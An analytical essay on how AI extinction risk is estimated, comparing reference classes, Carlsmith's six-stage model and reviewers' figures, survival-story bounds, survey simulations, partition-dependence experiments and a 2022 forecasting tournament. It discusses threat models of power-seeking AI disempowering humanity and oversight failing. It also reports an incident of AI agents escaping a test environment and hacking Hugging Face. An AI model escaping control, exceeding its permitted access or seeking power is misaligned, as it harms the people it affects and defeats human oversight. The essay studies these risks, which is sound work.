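In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor claim that there is no reference class for extinction by AI. They accept that how well past cases match a new one is a matter of degree. Coin tosses closely resemble earlier coin tosses. For car accidents, the choice of past data might change an estimate by 20%, which insurers can tolerate. Political events are harder to match with past cases. Before 2015, no country had left the eurozone, but Tetlock pointed out that a Greek exit could count as a failed negotiation, a withdrawal from an international agreement or a forced change of currency. Narayanan and Kapoor consider extinction by AI much harder to match than such events. In their view, animal extinctions, the Industrial Revolution and past accidents provide no evidence about whether anyone will build superintelligent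 AI or lose control of it.

The risk of human extinction is easier to estimate for asteroids than for AI. No asteroid has ever caused human extinction, but astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can use physics to estimate how often large ones occur and how much damage they would do. Nobody has a comparable theory connecting small AI accidents to the loss of human control.

"Nothing" seems too strong, since they also say the difference is one of degree. A poor comparison can still provide weak evidence. The fate of large animals makes it harder to believe that a more intelligent newcomer is always harmless, even if we can't use it to distinguish a 1% risk from a 10% risk. Their argument is more convincing against precise figures, especially those governments use to justify costly policies.

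People who agree on a comparison class and a method may still reach very different estimates. In *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood of Existential Hazards*, Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020) describe two estimates of the chance that research on modified flu viruses would start a pandemic. Both used the same simple model, which multiplies the chance of a laboratory infection by the chance that it spreads, but they differed by a factor of more than ten million.

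In their 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology", Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed the world over decades because people and organisations needed time to adapt. Factory owners, for instance, got the full benefit of electric motors only after redesigning their factories. If AI follows this pattern, people will have time to notice problems and fix them.

The comparison with electricity seems to rely on a reference class, though the two people who make it say that none exists. They can answer that they draw only qualitative lessons about how technologies spread, not a probability of extinction. But the comparison still supports treating catastrophe as unlikely, so it needs the same defence as any other reference class. Critics, including the forecasting group AI Futures Project, object that people have taken up AI much faster than earlier technologies.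 They also argue that AI could do much of the research and adaptation itself, which electricity could not. The comparison therefore fits AI that people use as a tool better than it fits the autonomous systems that worry people most.

In "'Outside View!' as Conversation-Halter", Yudkowsky objected to people who name a reference class and then dismiss every further argument as the unreliable inside view. Humbali, the character in his later dialogue about AI timelines, does much the same when he calls his own forecast the base rate. Freitas-Groff replies that people should start with a reference class and then adjust its base rate according to how strongly each argument favours catastrophe.

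Starting from a comparison class and then updating on evidence is the right procedure in principle, but the choice of class matters a lot. Someone who starts at 1 in 10,000 needs 16.5 bits of evidence to reach a 90% probability of catastrophe, while someone who starts at 1 in 6 needs 5.5. To reach 10%, the first person needs about 10 bits of evidence for catastrophe, and the second needs slight evidence against it. People may also count an argument twice. Someone who chooses the species class because they think intelligence gives its owner power over others has already used that argument and can't add it again as new evidence.

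Other critics say the exercise becomes "reference class tennis", in which one side cites the history of technology, the other cites the extinction of the mammoths, and both end up relying on intuition. Freitas-Groff finds this objection informative but not decisive, because some classes are more plausible than others and we can learn from the spread of results. His overall range for extinction, from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6, excludes some starting points, such as one in a million and 50%, but includes both 0.1% and 10%, the ones people in these disputes actually defend.

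### Extinctions that nobody could record

The historical record would contain no human extinction even if the risk had been very high, because nobody would have survived to write about it. Researchers call this gap in the record an "anthropic shadow". Beard and colleagues note that most estimates of existential risk do not account for it.

If 1,000 planets each produced 80 threatening inventions, and each invention had a 5% chance of killing everyone on its planet, about 17 planets would still have inhabitants. Historians on all 17 would count 80 inventions and no extinctions. Using Laplace's rule, they would estimate that the next invention had a 1.2% chance of killing everyone, when the true chance was still 5%.

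A clean record may still be evidence of safety. If we add another 1,000 planets on which inventions are harmless, all of them survive, so about 98% of the surviving planets are safe ones. If we think of ourselves as a random survivor from all 2,000 planets, our survival through 80 inventions is a good reason to think that the risk is low, but it isn't evidence either way if we think we were bound to find ourselves alive whatever the risk.

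Freitas-Groff points out that the objection applies mainly to natural risks, which have threatened humans for a very long time, and much less to recent dangers such as engineered diseases. The objection also doesn't rule out evidence from the extinctions of other animals that humans caused, because humans survived to find the animals' remains.

### Near misses and AI systems so far

Near misses can supply some of the missing data, because people survive to describe them. Beard and colleagues cite the risk analyst Gordon Woo, who argues that we should sometimes ask how a near miss could have turned out worse, since a short record usually contains too few rare disasters. But someone has to judge how close each event came to disaster.

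Freitas-Groff used past AI failures as a comparison class. He took reports from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of failures involving AI, and tried to extrapolate from the number of people killed to the death of all eight billion. His estimates of the annual chance of extinction ranged from zero to about 1 in 10,000, depending on the type of curve he fitted. None of the curves passed a statistical test of fit. At most a few dozen incidents had involved deaths, and he considers this comparison class uninformative about extinction.

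Even far better data wouldn't solve the problem. titotal describes a study of more than 13,000 terrorist attacks over 50 years, in which death tolls closely followed a simple mathematical curve. Extending the curve to the whole human population gives a 3-in-a-billion chance of extinction from a terrorist attack in the next 50 years. He advises against taking this figure seriously, because the data cover attacks whose death tolls differ by a factor of about a thousand, and the extrapolation goes ten million times further. A slight bend in the curve could lower the result a thousandfold. A similar curve for AI would probably give a very low figure too, but it would describe systems people have already used, while the concern is about much more powerful ones.

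A count of deaths leaves out incidents like the one Geoffrey Hinton pointed to in October 2026, in which AI agents broke out of a closed test environment and hacked Hugging Face. Such a break-in is more relevant to the loss of human control than most fatal accidents with self-driving cars. If we count escapes instead of deaths, the observed frequency is no longer zero.

We would then need the chance that an escape becomes permanently uncontrollable, which has never happened. After 20 contained escapes, for example, Laplace's rule would give the next one a 1 in 22 chance of becoming uncontrollable. That figure might be much too high, because the rule again starts from 50%. It might also be too low, because the next AI system to escape may be more capable than any of the previous 20.

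## Estimates built by multiplying stages

An AI system that escaped from its developers would cause a catastrophe only if it also withstood every attempt to shut it down and then gained enough power to stop humanity from ever recovering. No past event covers this whole sequence, so many forecasters divide it into stages, estimate the chance of each and multiply. They don't have to choose a starting probability for catastrophe as a whole, but the way they divide the sequence implies one. A forecaster who is completely unsure about every stage still gets a definite answer, which depends on how many stages there are and whether they lead to catastrophe or to safety.

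### Carlsmith's six stages

The best-known estimate of this kind is in Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021). It gives the chance that power-seeking AI systems will, by 2070, cause an existential catastrophe, meaning an event that drastically reduces the value of the futures open to humanity. These systems outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power (such as scientific research or military strategy), make plans, and understand how power over people would help them carry out those plans. Carlsmith calls them APS systems, for "advanced, planning, strategically aware".

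| Stage | Chance, if the earlier stages have happened | Chance of getting this far |
|---|---|---|
| Building APS systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Systems that won't seek power are much harder to build than dangerous ones that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
| Some deployed systems seek power and do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
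| They permanently disempower nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

The two 40% figures lower the total most. Carlsmith expects it to be very hard to build a system that would never seek power in any situation, but a system only has to behave well in the situations it actually meets, and developers will test it and have strong reasons not to release one that fails. At the fifth stage, he points out that $1 trillion in damage, about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, is still far short of disempowering everyone.

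He describes the numbers as unstable. When he tried low and high figures for each stage, the total ranged from about 1% to about 40%, and his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood. In May 2022 he raised it to more than 10%, without giving new figures for the stages. Someone who now considers the first two stages certain would get 9.9% from his other four figures, so AI progress alone could account for most of an increase that large.

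### Five coin tosses, counted two ways

Suppose a catastrophe requires k steps, and a person who knows nothing about them gives each a chance of 1/2, assuming the earlier ones have happened. The probability of catastrophe is then 1/2^k. If instead safety requires k steps and each gets 1/2 in the same way, the probability of safety is 1/2^k and the probability of catastrophe is 1 − 1/2^k.

Here are five steps to catastrophe:

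1. Someone builds superhuman AI.
2. Ordinary training fails to align it.
3. Researchers don't find a better method in time.
4. Nobody shuts it down after a near miss.
5. It is able to overpower humanity.

With a chance of 1/2 for each, catastrophe has a probability of 1/32, or 3.1%. Now consider five steps to safety:

1. Researchers learn how to align superhuman AI.
2. They do so before anyone builds it.
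3. Every company that builds it uses their method.
4. Nobody uses an obedient AI to seize power.
5. People stay in charge as AI does more and more of the world's work.

If all five are necessary, humanity is safe with a probability of 1/32, and catastrophe has a probability of 31/32, or 96.9%.

| Number of steps (k) | Catastrophe, if the steps lead to catastrophe | Catastrophe, if the steps lead to safety |
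|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 3 | 12.5% | 87.5% |
| 5 | 3.1% | 96.9% |
| 6 | 1.6% | 98.4% |

This is another case of partition dependence, and here it can move the estimate from near-certain safety to near-certain catastrophe. Neither list covers every way its outcome could happen. Humanity could survive without every step on the second list if nobody ever builds superhuman AI, and a dictator could cause a catastrophe without every step on the first by misusing an AI that works exactly as intended.

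Carlsmith's estimate of 5.1% is the product of probabilities for six stages. Assigning 50% to each stage to represent ignorance would give 1.6%, so his estimate is about three times as high as that baseline. It looks optimistic to a critic who instead starts from 50% for catastrophe as a whole.

### What the reviewers changed

Open Philanthropy, where Carlsmith worked, asked outside experts to review his report, and they disagreed widely. The philosopher David Thorstad was far less worried than Carlsmith. The forecaster Eli Lifland gave 30%. Soares's *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* gave 77% using a shorter version of the argument and 69% using all six stages.

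| Stage | Carlsmith | Lifland | Soares |
|---|---|---|---|
| APS systems are feasible | 65% | 65% | 85% |
| Strong incentives | 80% | 90% | 100% |
| Safe systems much harder to build | 40% | 75% | 90% |
| Over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 90% | 95% |
| Permanent disempowerment | 40% | 80% | 95% |
| Existential catastrophe | 95% | 95% | 100% |
| **Product** | **5.1%** | **30%** | **69%** |

Lifland agrees with Carlsmith about the first and last stages, and his other figures are at most double Carlsmith's. Multiplying the stages compounds these moderate differences, so his total is nearly six times as high.

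Soares differs most from Carlsmith on how hard alignment is and on whether people would recover from a first disaster. He doubts that an AI capable of doing $1 trillion of damage would usually stop short of killing everyone, so he expects few warnings. He also thinks people would waste any they got. He argues that the coronavirus was a $10 trillion warning about pandemics, and governments still haven't stopped risky research on viruses. Carlsmith found this example fairly compelling, but he replied that people had reacted strongly to the much smaller nuclear accidents at Chernobyl and Three Mile Island. If a rogue AI killed 50 million people before anyone could stop it, Carlsmith would expect research bans and even threats of war against countries that continued the research.

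Soares also objected to the structure of the estimate. Someone who tries to sound reasonably uncertain about each stage, by giving it a probability of about 1/2, will end up near 1/64 with six stages and near 1/8 with three. Carlsmith's 5% is close to the geometric mean of the two, 4.4%, and Soares worried that the number of stages produced it. His own estimates also varied with the number of stages. He gave 77% with three and 69% with six, on the same evidence and in the same set of comments, and he thought both were too low.

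Carlsmith had tried to guard against this. An appendix to his report reduces the argument to three stages, with probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%, and restates it in terms of survival, which comes out at about 95%. Soares replied that the restatement changes nothing, because humanity still survives if any one of the stages does not happen. He argued that a real test would list things that must all go right. In his example, humanity survives only if it has at least 20 years to prepare, the alignment problem is fairly easy and the research community is competent. Chances of 50%, 75% and 60% for these give a 22.5% chance of survival.

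Carlsmith answered that the estimate then depends on whether humanity really needs all three. If it has a 40% chance of surviving when at least one is missing, and is sure to survive when all three are present, its overall chance of survival rises from 22.5% to 53.5%. He added that some claims do require many things to happen, such as a prediction that someone will win the lottery and then be struck by lightning while a shark is eating them. Others need fewer, so a good argument should have as many stages as its subject requires.

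This standard is reasonable, but applying it takes judgment, and Soares and Carlsmith judge differently. Soares thinks survival is the outcome that requires many things to go right. Carlsmith thinks a prediction of catastrophe depends on at least two or three separate claims that people can reasonably doubt: that advanced AI will arrive, that alignment is hard, and that people will fail to cope.

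Lifland argues that Carlsmith's report should ask readers how humanity could reach a state in which a catastrophe is very unlikely, rather than how humanity might avoid one. He notes that players of strategy board games often plan by working towards a position from which they can expect to win. Readers of the report tend to imagine one AI system and ask whether it would take over, but lasting safety requires that nobody anywhere deploys a system that would. If 20 developers each have an independent 5% chance of deploying such a system, the chance that at least one does is 64%.

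Carlsmith agreed that it is important to reach a state where nobody deploys such systems. But he thought estimating the chance of a good future would raise too many other questions, such as whether people would misuse aligned AI or face disasters unrelated to AI.

### What goes wrong in the multiple-stage fallacy

Yudkowsky calls the general problem the "multiple-stage fallacy". Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy* illustrates it with a forecast by the statistician Nate Silver. In August 2015, Silver gave Donald Trump about a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination, reasoning that Trump would have to pass six stages and had at best a 50% chance at each. By late March 2016, Trump had passed four. Silver's figures implied a 25% chance of passing the other two, while prediction markets gave Trump a 75% chance of the nomination.

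Multiplying isn't a mistake in itself. For any three events,

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B, given A) × P(C, given A and B)

and the same pattern holds for any number of events. The formula is always true, but it requires each figure to take account of everything a person would have learned from the earlier stages.

Suppose a candidate in a race must pass six stages. There is a 10% chance that the candidate is strong and has a 90% chance of passing each stage. Otherwise, the candidate is weak and has a 30% chance at each. Before the race, the chance of passing any given stage is 36%, and multiplying that figure by itself for all six stages gives 0.2%. The correct answer is 5.4%, about 25 times as high. Each success is evidence that the candidate is strong, so the chances to multiply for the successive stages are 36%, 45%, 60%, 75%, 84% and 88%. After four successes, the candidate has a 74%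 chance of passing the last two stages.

In practice, people who multiply stages tend to go wrong in four ways:

- They know they should assume that the earlier stages have happened, but they don't change their view of the world as much as they would if they had seen it happen.
- They list only one route to the outcome. Silver's sixth stage was a fight at the party convention, and Trump won enough delegates to avoid one.
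- They avoid figures near 0% and 100% because these sound overconfident. Arbital notes that the market's 75% required something like an 80% chance of winning enough delegates and a 90% chance of surviving the convention.
- If they already doubt the conclusion, they are tempted to add stages.

One check is to split a stage in two and see whether the total changes. Someone who gives a stage 40% should give its halves probabilities that multiply to 40%, such as 80% and 50%. If they instead give each half 60%, the stage's probability falls to 36% without any new evidence.

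Carlsmith avoids the simplest error covered by the charge, because he states every figure on the assumption that the earlier stages have happened. We can't tell from the figures whether he adjusted the later ones enough. He told Soares that a common cause, such as very sudden AI progress or general incompetence, might link the stages, and that he was considering a higher figure for the fifth stage. He also says that his total is a lower bound, since a catastrophe could happen even if one of his stages didn't, and would add a percentage point or two for this.

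But reaching one stage can also make the next less likely. A disaster costing $1 trillion would show that AI systems are dangerous and that people had failed to control them, which is a reason to expect worse, but it might also frighten governments into acting. Carlsmith and Soares weigh these effects differently, and we can't tell which of them is right by counting stages.

Yudkowsky's recommendation to avoid the method altogether seems too strong, because people who estimate the chance of a catastrophe directly can make the opposite mistake. A detailed story often sounds more likely than any single part of it, although it can't be more likely. Carlsmith similarly warns that an argument with very few stages can hide how many things have to happen.

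### The dispute over 2.6%

A philosophy blogger known as Bentham's Bulldog revived the argument in a review of Yudkowsky and Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The blogger's estimate uses the same five steps to catastrophe as the list above, with these figures:

0.9 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.8 = 2.6%

He gives a 90% chance that someone eventually builds superhuman AI, a 30% chance that ordinary training fails to align it, a 30% chance that better methods also fail, a 40% chance that nobody shuts it down after a near miss, and an 80% chance that the AI could then kill or disempower everyone. Multiplying these gives 2.6%, a risk he considers insane even though he calls himself an optimist. Assigning 50% to each of the five stages would have given a similar result, 3.1%.

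An alignment researcher replied in *Bentham's Bulldog is wrong about AI risk* that the estimate commits the multiple-stage fallacy. Bentham's Bulldog already knew about the fallacy and denied committing it. He had assumed at each stage that the earlier safeguards had failed, and he saw no reason for these failures to make the next one nearly certain. He thought Silver's case was different because a candidate who has won several stages will probably win the rest.

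The researcher wasn't satisfied, because Bentham's Bulldog had also defended his figures by taking an "outside view" of each step. The reply uses the same method to reach the opposite conclusion. To survive superhuman AI for a century, humanity has to survive it in 2026, then in 2027, and so on. Even a 99% chance of surviving each year implies a 63% chance that AI kills everyone within 100 years.

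We can also test how a common cause of failure would change the total. If ordinary training fails to align AI, alignment is probably harder than Bentham's Bulldog expected, so the better methods should be more likely to fail too. Raising their chance of failure from 30% to 60% doubles the total to 5.2%. If the same difficulty also raises the chance that a shutdown fails from 40% to 70%, the total becomes 9.1%. He may have already allowed for some of this, but the estimate is sensitive to it.

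The researcher's other objection is that the five stages leave out several routes to catastrophe. Someone could use an obedient AI to build a biological weapon, one rogue system could hold humanity hostage even if most were aligned, and people could gradually lose out to AI in the economy. Bentham's Bulldog does consider other routes and gives them about 8%, compared with 2.6% for his five stages. His total estimate for extinction or permanent disempowerment is about 10%, so quoting only the 2.6% leaves out most of the risk he sees.

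### Counting the ways to survive

Other forecasters start with how humanity could survive. *AI Survival Stories*, by Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, describes four ways it could avoid destruction by AI over the next few thousand years. Their definition of destruction includes extinction, a drastic and lasting fall in population, and the loss of people's ability to make meaningful choices, but not AI merely holding political power.

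- **Technical plateau:** scientists never manage to build extremely powerful AI.
- **Cultural plateau:** humanity bans it.
- **Alignment:** powerful AI systems have goals that keep them from destroying humanity.
- **Oversight:** people reliably detect and disable the systems that would.

Humanity is destroyed only if all four routes to survival fail. Cappelen and colleagues calculate the probability of destruction from the estimates of several imaginary people, who each judge how likely each route is to succeed if the earlier ones have failed.

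| Person | Technical plateau | Cultural plateau | Alignment | Oversight | Humanity is destroyed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.01% |
| Moderate optimist | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6.25% |
| Alignment fan | 10% | 20% | 50% | 40% | 21.6% |
| Cultural plateau fan | 5% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 47.9% |
| Pessimist | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 65.6% |

The pessimist's chance of destruction is 6,561 times the strong optimist's, although their figures for each route differ only by a factor of nine. Cappelen and colleagues also describe a person who gives each route between 5% and 25%, and report a chance of destruction of roughly 24% to 81%. The lower figure should be 32%, which is 0.75 to the fourth power.

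They argue that every route faces serious obstacles, so the strong optimist's figures are unreasonable and the risk is probably at least 5%. Even if the two plateaus together have an 80% chance of saving humanity, keeping the total risk below 5% would require being more than 75% sure that alignment or oversight will work if both plateaus fail. Their case against oversight resembles the argument about surviving every year of a century. Safety methods may lag behind each new generation of AI for a period, and even small risks add up over thousands of years.

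Debates about AI usually assume that humanity will survive and ask how it might not. Vredenburgh (2025), in *AI survival stories, types of risk, and the precautionary principle*, observes that Cappelen and colleagues instead assume that powerful AI will destroy humanity and ask what could save it. But their arithmetic doesn't make destruction the default, because destruction requires every route to survival to fail. Someone who gives each of their four routes a 50% chance of success gets a 6.25% chance of destruction, and a fifth route with the same chance would halve that. Adding routes to survival therefore lowers the estimate, just as adding stages to a catastrophe does.

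Dung (2025), in *Estimating the probability of AI existential catastrophe*, makes the related criticism that anyone who overlooks a way people could survive will overestimate the risk. For example, there might be many superhuman AI systems with conflicting goals, none able to take over because the others would stop it. People would then survive without a plateau, alignment or much human oversight. Adding "some other way" to the list of ways to survive doesn't solve the problem, because nobody can estimate the chance of something they haven't thought of.

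Dung concludes that survival stories give an upper bound on the risk, while arguments like Carlsmith's give a lower bound because they overlook routes to catastrophe. Using both would give a range containing the true risk, and if the lower bound exceeded the upper one, at least one estimate must be wrong. In their reply, Cappelen and colleagues accept that survival stories give an upper bound and are happy to add a fifth story about rival AI systems. They doubt that the overestimate is large. Similarly, a host who estimates the chance that a friend will miss a party by listing the obvious reasons, such as illness or a cancelled babysitter, will seldom be far wrong.

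The comparison with a party offers limited reassurance because hosts know from experience why people miss parties, but nobody has seen a species survive superhuman AI. Dung's bounds also depend on the figures used in each estimate. If Carlsmith's 40% for the difficulty of alignment is too high, his total could exceed the true risk even though he left out some routes to catastrophe. His estimate stops in 2070, while the survival stories cover thousands of years, so the two can't yet serve as bounds on the same probability.

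### Replacing each figure with a spread of answers

Carlsmith and Bentham's Bulldog each multiplied a single figure per stage. Bates, in *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, instead used a spread of answers for each stage. Bates entered the essay in a contest run by the Future Fund, a foundation offering prizes for arguments that would change its view of AI risk. The fund put the chance of catastrophe at 15% if someone invents AGI.

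Bates asked 42 people interested in AI risk a version of Carlsmith's questions that had no 2070 deadline and was conditional on someone inventing AGI. Multiplying the average answers gave an 18.7% chance that an out-of-control AGI causes a catastrophe. When Bates asked for that chance directly, the average answer was 23.2%.

The next step was a simulation, using a method that Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord had developed to study why we see no signs of alien civilisations:

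1. For each stage, pick one person's answer at random.
2. Multiply the chosen answers to get one possible value for the risk.
3. Repeat this 5,000 times.

About half of the results were below 3%, and about 5% were 50% or more. Bates's summary figure, the geometric mean of the odds, was about 1.6%.

Low answers have so much influence because high ones can't offset them. Four stages at 60% and a fifth at 10% multiply to 1.3%, and adding a sixth at 100% doesn't raise the total. Bates concludes that we probably live in a low-risk world, but adds that a pessimist could describe the same results differently, by saying that if we found out we don't, we would have to conclude that the danger is much greater than we thought.

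A smaller example shows how the simulation can produce mostly low results without changing their average. Suppose there are two stages, and for each, half the respondents say 10% and half say 90%. Picking answers at random gives 1%, 9%, 9% or 81%, all equally likely. Three of the four results are below 10%, just as most of Bates's results were low. But their ordinary average is 25%, the same as we get by multiplying the two average answers, 50% and 50%.

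When the draws for different stages are independent, drawing answers at random makes low results common but doesn't reduce the ordinary average. One critic put the ordinary average of Bates's simulated results at 9.65%, six times the headline figure. If the model had drawn independently from the raw answers, that average should have been close to 18.7%, so something else in the model probably accounts for part of the fall.

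### The two averages

The geometric mean of two sets of odds is the square root of their product. Suppose there are two equally likely worlds, one with a 50% risk of catastrophe and the other with a 0.1% risk.

| Average | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean of the probabilities | (50% + 0.1%) / 2 | about 25% |
| Geometric mean of the odds | √(1 × 1/999) = 0.032, converted to a probability | about 3% |

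Someone who doesn't know which world they live in should use 25%, just as an unsure forecaster should report the mean of the possible risks. An insurer that used the 3% figure might charge $3 for a policy that pays $100 in a catastrophe. It would pay out about $25 per policy on average and soon go bankrupt.

The 3% could be a good answer if the question were how to combine the estimates of two equally well-informed forecasters, one who gives 50% and one who gives 0.1%. It comes from taking the geometric mean of their odds, a method that gives the same result whether we update on new evidence before or after combining the estimates. If both forecasters learn something with a likelihood ratio of 3, the result is about 9% either way. With the arithmetic mean, updating first gives 38% and combining first gives 50%.

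Bates took the geometric mean of the odds. If a coin is equally likely to have a 99% or a 1% chance of landing heads, this method gives 50% for both heads and tails. Some critics objected that a geometric mean gives 9.9% for each, but that is the result of averaging the probabilities instead of the odds. The more serious objection is that a foundation deciding how to spend money needs the probability on which it should bet, so it should take the ordinary arithmetic average over the possible worlds. Bates replied that there are reasonable arguments for either average, and that the distribution matters more than any single summary of it.

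It isn't clear that Bates's results fit either use. Survey answers are opinions, so half of the results falling below 3% doesn't mean there is a 50% chance that the risk is that low. Each result also combines answers from different people, so it isn't any one person's forecast. Combining answers this way can change the average substantially. If one respondent says 90% for both of two stages and another says 10% for both, their totals are 81% and 1%, which average 41%. Mixing their answers at random lowers the average to 25%, because it sometimes pairs one respondent's 90% with the other's 10%.

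Bates recommends spending more on finding out whether we live in a high-risk or a low-risk world, which makes sense if researchers can tell the two apart. But the same overall risk can come from many distributions. A 10% risk could be an even chance of 19% or 1%, or a one-in-ten chance of 99.1% and a nine-in-ten chance of 0.1%. The choice between distributions affects what people should do only if it reflects something they could discover or something that would change how well their efforts work.

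## How the wording of a question changes the answers

Bates's respondents gave a higher chance of catastrophe when asked for it directly than their answers about the separate stages implied. Psychologists have found much larger gaps between the answers people give when asked for the same opinion in two ways. In particular, people who know little about a question tend to start by giving equal probability to each outcome it seems to list. They apply the principle of indifference unprompted, so their answers also depend on how the question divides up the outcomes (partition dependence).

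### Two ways to ask about Sunday

Fox and Rottenstreich (2003), in *Partition Priming in Judgment Under Uncertainty*, asked some people for the probability that Sunday would be hotter than any other day next week, and others for the probability that the hottest day of the week would be Sunday. Both questions describe the same event, but the first wording suggests two outcomes, Sunday being hottest or not, with equal shares of 1/2, while the second suggests seven, one for each day, with shares of 1/7. The median answers were 30% and 15%, respectively, according to Fox, Bardolet and Lieb (2005), in *Partition Dependence in Decision Analysis, Resource Allocation, and Consumer Choice*.

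Fox and Rottenstreich tested whether the second kind of wording simply makes people give lower numbers. They used an event that covered five of the seven days, so equal shares among the days gave 5/7, or 71%, which is more than 1/2. This time the second wording produced the higher average, 72% against 61%.

In *Revisiting partition priming in judgement under uncertainty*, Ding and Feldman (2025) repeated most of the experiments with 603 Americans online. The table gives the median answers to three of the questions, with the two-outcome wording first.

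| Event | Equal shares suggested | 2003 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunday is the hottest day | 50% or 14% | 30% and 15% | 24% and 15% |
| The hottest day is one of five | 50% or 71% | 69% and 71% | 60% and 71% |
| A job candidate gets an offer | 50% or 10% | 40% and 23% | 70% and 50% |

Participants read part of a recommendation letter before answering the question about the candidate, so the wording mattered even when they had some relevant information. But most of the effects were smaller than in 2003, and the wording had no clear effect on answers about whether one company's shares would rise more than any others in the Dow Jones index.

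The effect of wording on a choice between a safer option and a bet also failed to replicate. In 2003, 23% of people took the bet when its wording suggested two outcomes, and 11% when it suggested many. In 2025, the figures were 21% and 24%. Wording may change the probability people state without changing what they do. But the later participants, unlike the original ones, had no chance of receiving what they chose, so they had less reason to think carefully.

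### Anchoring, adjusting and expertise

Fox and Clemen (2005), in *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis*, propose an explanation in two steps. A person first gives every listed outcome an equal share, then adjusts for what they know about the differences between the outcomes, but stops adjusting too soon. We can write a simple version as a weighted average, where a is the weight on the equal share:

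stated probability = a × equal share + (1 − a) × the person's own view

If researchers ask a person about the same event using two different lists, they get two equations and can solve for both a and the person's own view.

Fox and Clemen asked members of the Decision Analysis Society, many of whom study how to make this kind of estimate, how many members the society would have in five years. One group saw "more than 1,000" as one of five ranges, so its equal share was 20%. The other group saw it split into four of the five ranges, with a combined equal share of 80%. The first group's median answer was 12%, and the second group's was 27%. The equal shares differ by 60 percentage points and the answers by 15, so a, the weight on the equal share, is 15/60, or 25%. This implies that the members' own view was about 9%.

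Fox and Clemen also asked business students where two stock indexes would close at the end of the year. On a scale from 0 to 10, the students' median rating of their own knowledge was 7 for the American NASDAQ and 0 for the index in Jakarta.

| Event | Equal shares on the two lists | Median answers | Weight on the equal share |
|---|---|---|---|
| The society has more than 1,000 members | 20% and 80% | 12% and 27% | 25% |
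| NASDAQ closes at 4,000 or below | 25% and 75% | 25% and 50% | 50% |
| The Jakarta index closes at 4,000 or below | 25% and 75% | 25% and 75% | 100% |

These weights are rough because each pair of medians comes from different people, but they suggest that knowledge weakens the effect without removing it. An experiment by See, Fox and Rottenstreich had the same result. They flashed coloured shapes on a screen and asked people how often each shape or colour had appeared. The answers leaned towards 1/4 for each of the four shapes and 1/2 for each of the two colours, and they leaned less after more practice.

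Suppose a person thinks AI catastrophe has a 5% chance, but their answer gives 25% weight to an equal split among the listed outcomes. If asked only whether a catastrophe will happen, they would answer about 16%. If catastrophe were one of ten listed outcomes, they would answer about 6%.

But the formula with a weight of 25% can't describe everyone, because it makes 12.5% the lowest possible answer to a yes-or-no question, and many people give far lower estimates of AI catastrophe. Someone who answers 0.4% can be giving the equal share a weight of at most 0.8%. Even that weight could account for the whole answer if the person's own estimate were practically zero.

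The causes a question lists also affect the answers. In 1978, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein asked people to estimate the probabilities of different reasons a car might fail to start. When some causes were removed from the list, people should have added all of the probability of those causes to "all other causes." They added only part of it and spread the rest over the causes still listed. The usual explanation was that people forget causes they can't see.

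Fox and Clemen tested this explanation by asking which business school would come top of the next *Business Week* ranking. People didn't give "a school other than Wharton" a higher probability when the question named Chicago, Harvard, Kellogg and Stanford as examples, but the total was higher when they gave each school a separate probability. So the number of blanks people have to fill in seems to matter more than whether they remember the possibilities. If the same is true of AI, a questionnaire with separate blanks for engineered diseases, wars and loss of control would get a higher total than one with a single blank for catastrophe, even if the single blank mentioned all three.

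The way a question divides the outcomes can affect people's answers even when they give a lower and an upper probability instead of a single one. *Partition priming in judgments of imprecise probabilities* reports two studies that found this effect in untrained people.

### Whether markets correct the bias

In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay a fixed amount if an event happens. If a contract that pays $1 costs 12 cents, the price implies a chance of about 12%. Traders can profit from other people's mistakes, so we might expect the effect of wording to disappear. For example, if the contracts for four separate ranges cost more in total than one contract covering all four, a trader could profit by selling the four and buying the one.

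Sonnemann and colleagues (2013), in *How psychological framing affects economic market prices in the lab and field*, looked for the effect in four settings:

- a two-hour laboratory market;
- an experiment lasting several weeks, in which people traded on basketball games and the football World Cup;
- markets in which traders bet on economic statistics;
- betting on horse races.

In the two experiments, splitting an event into separate contracts clearly raised its total price, and combining events lowered it. Data from the other two markets fit the same pattern. Traders at major financial institutions took part in some of these markets, according to Caltech's *Psychology Influences Markets*, so the bias wasn't confined to students.

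The racing data covered 6.3 million starts between 1992 and 2001, according to *Business Briefings* (2013). Bettors overrated long shots more in races with fewer horses, as they would if their estimates leaned towards an equal chance for every horse. An equal chance is 20% with five horses and 9% with eleven, so this leaning would raise the estimate for a horse with a true chance of 5% more in the smaller race.

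Each result might have another explanation. Racing bettors, for instance, might enjoy backing outsiders. But Sonnemann and colleagues argue that no single alternative explains all four results. A market in AI catastrophe would be even less able to correct prices than these markets were, because nobody could collect on a bet that humanity would go extinct.

### The tournament of 2022

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022, was an attempt to get more careful estimates. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* describes the tournament's two main groups as superforecasters and experts on the various risks. The institute and Bridget Williams count 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. Participants received background material that included earlier expert estimates, and debated their forecasts over several stages.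 The organisers rewarded persuasive arguments as well as accuracy. They also asked 912 college graduates some of the same questions.

The median estimates of extinction caused by AI were:

| Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |
| Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| College graduates | 0.001% | 1% | 2% |

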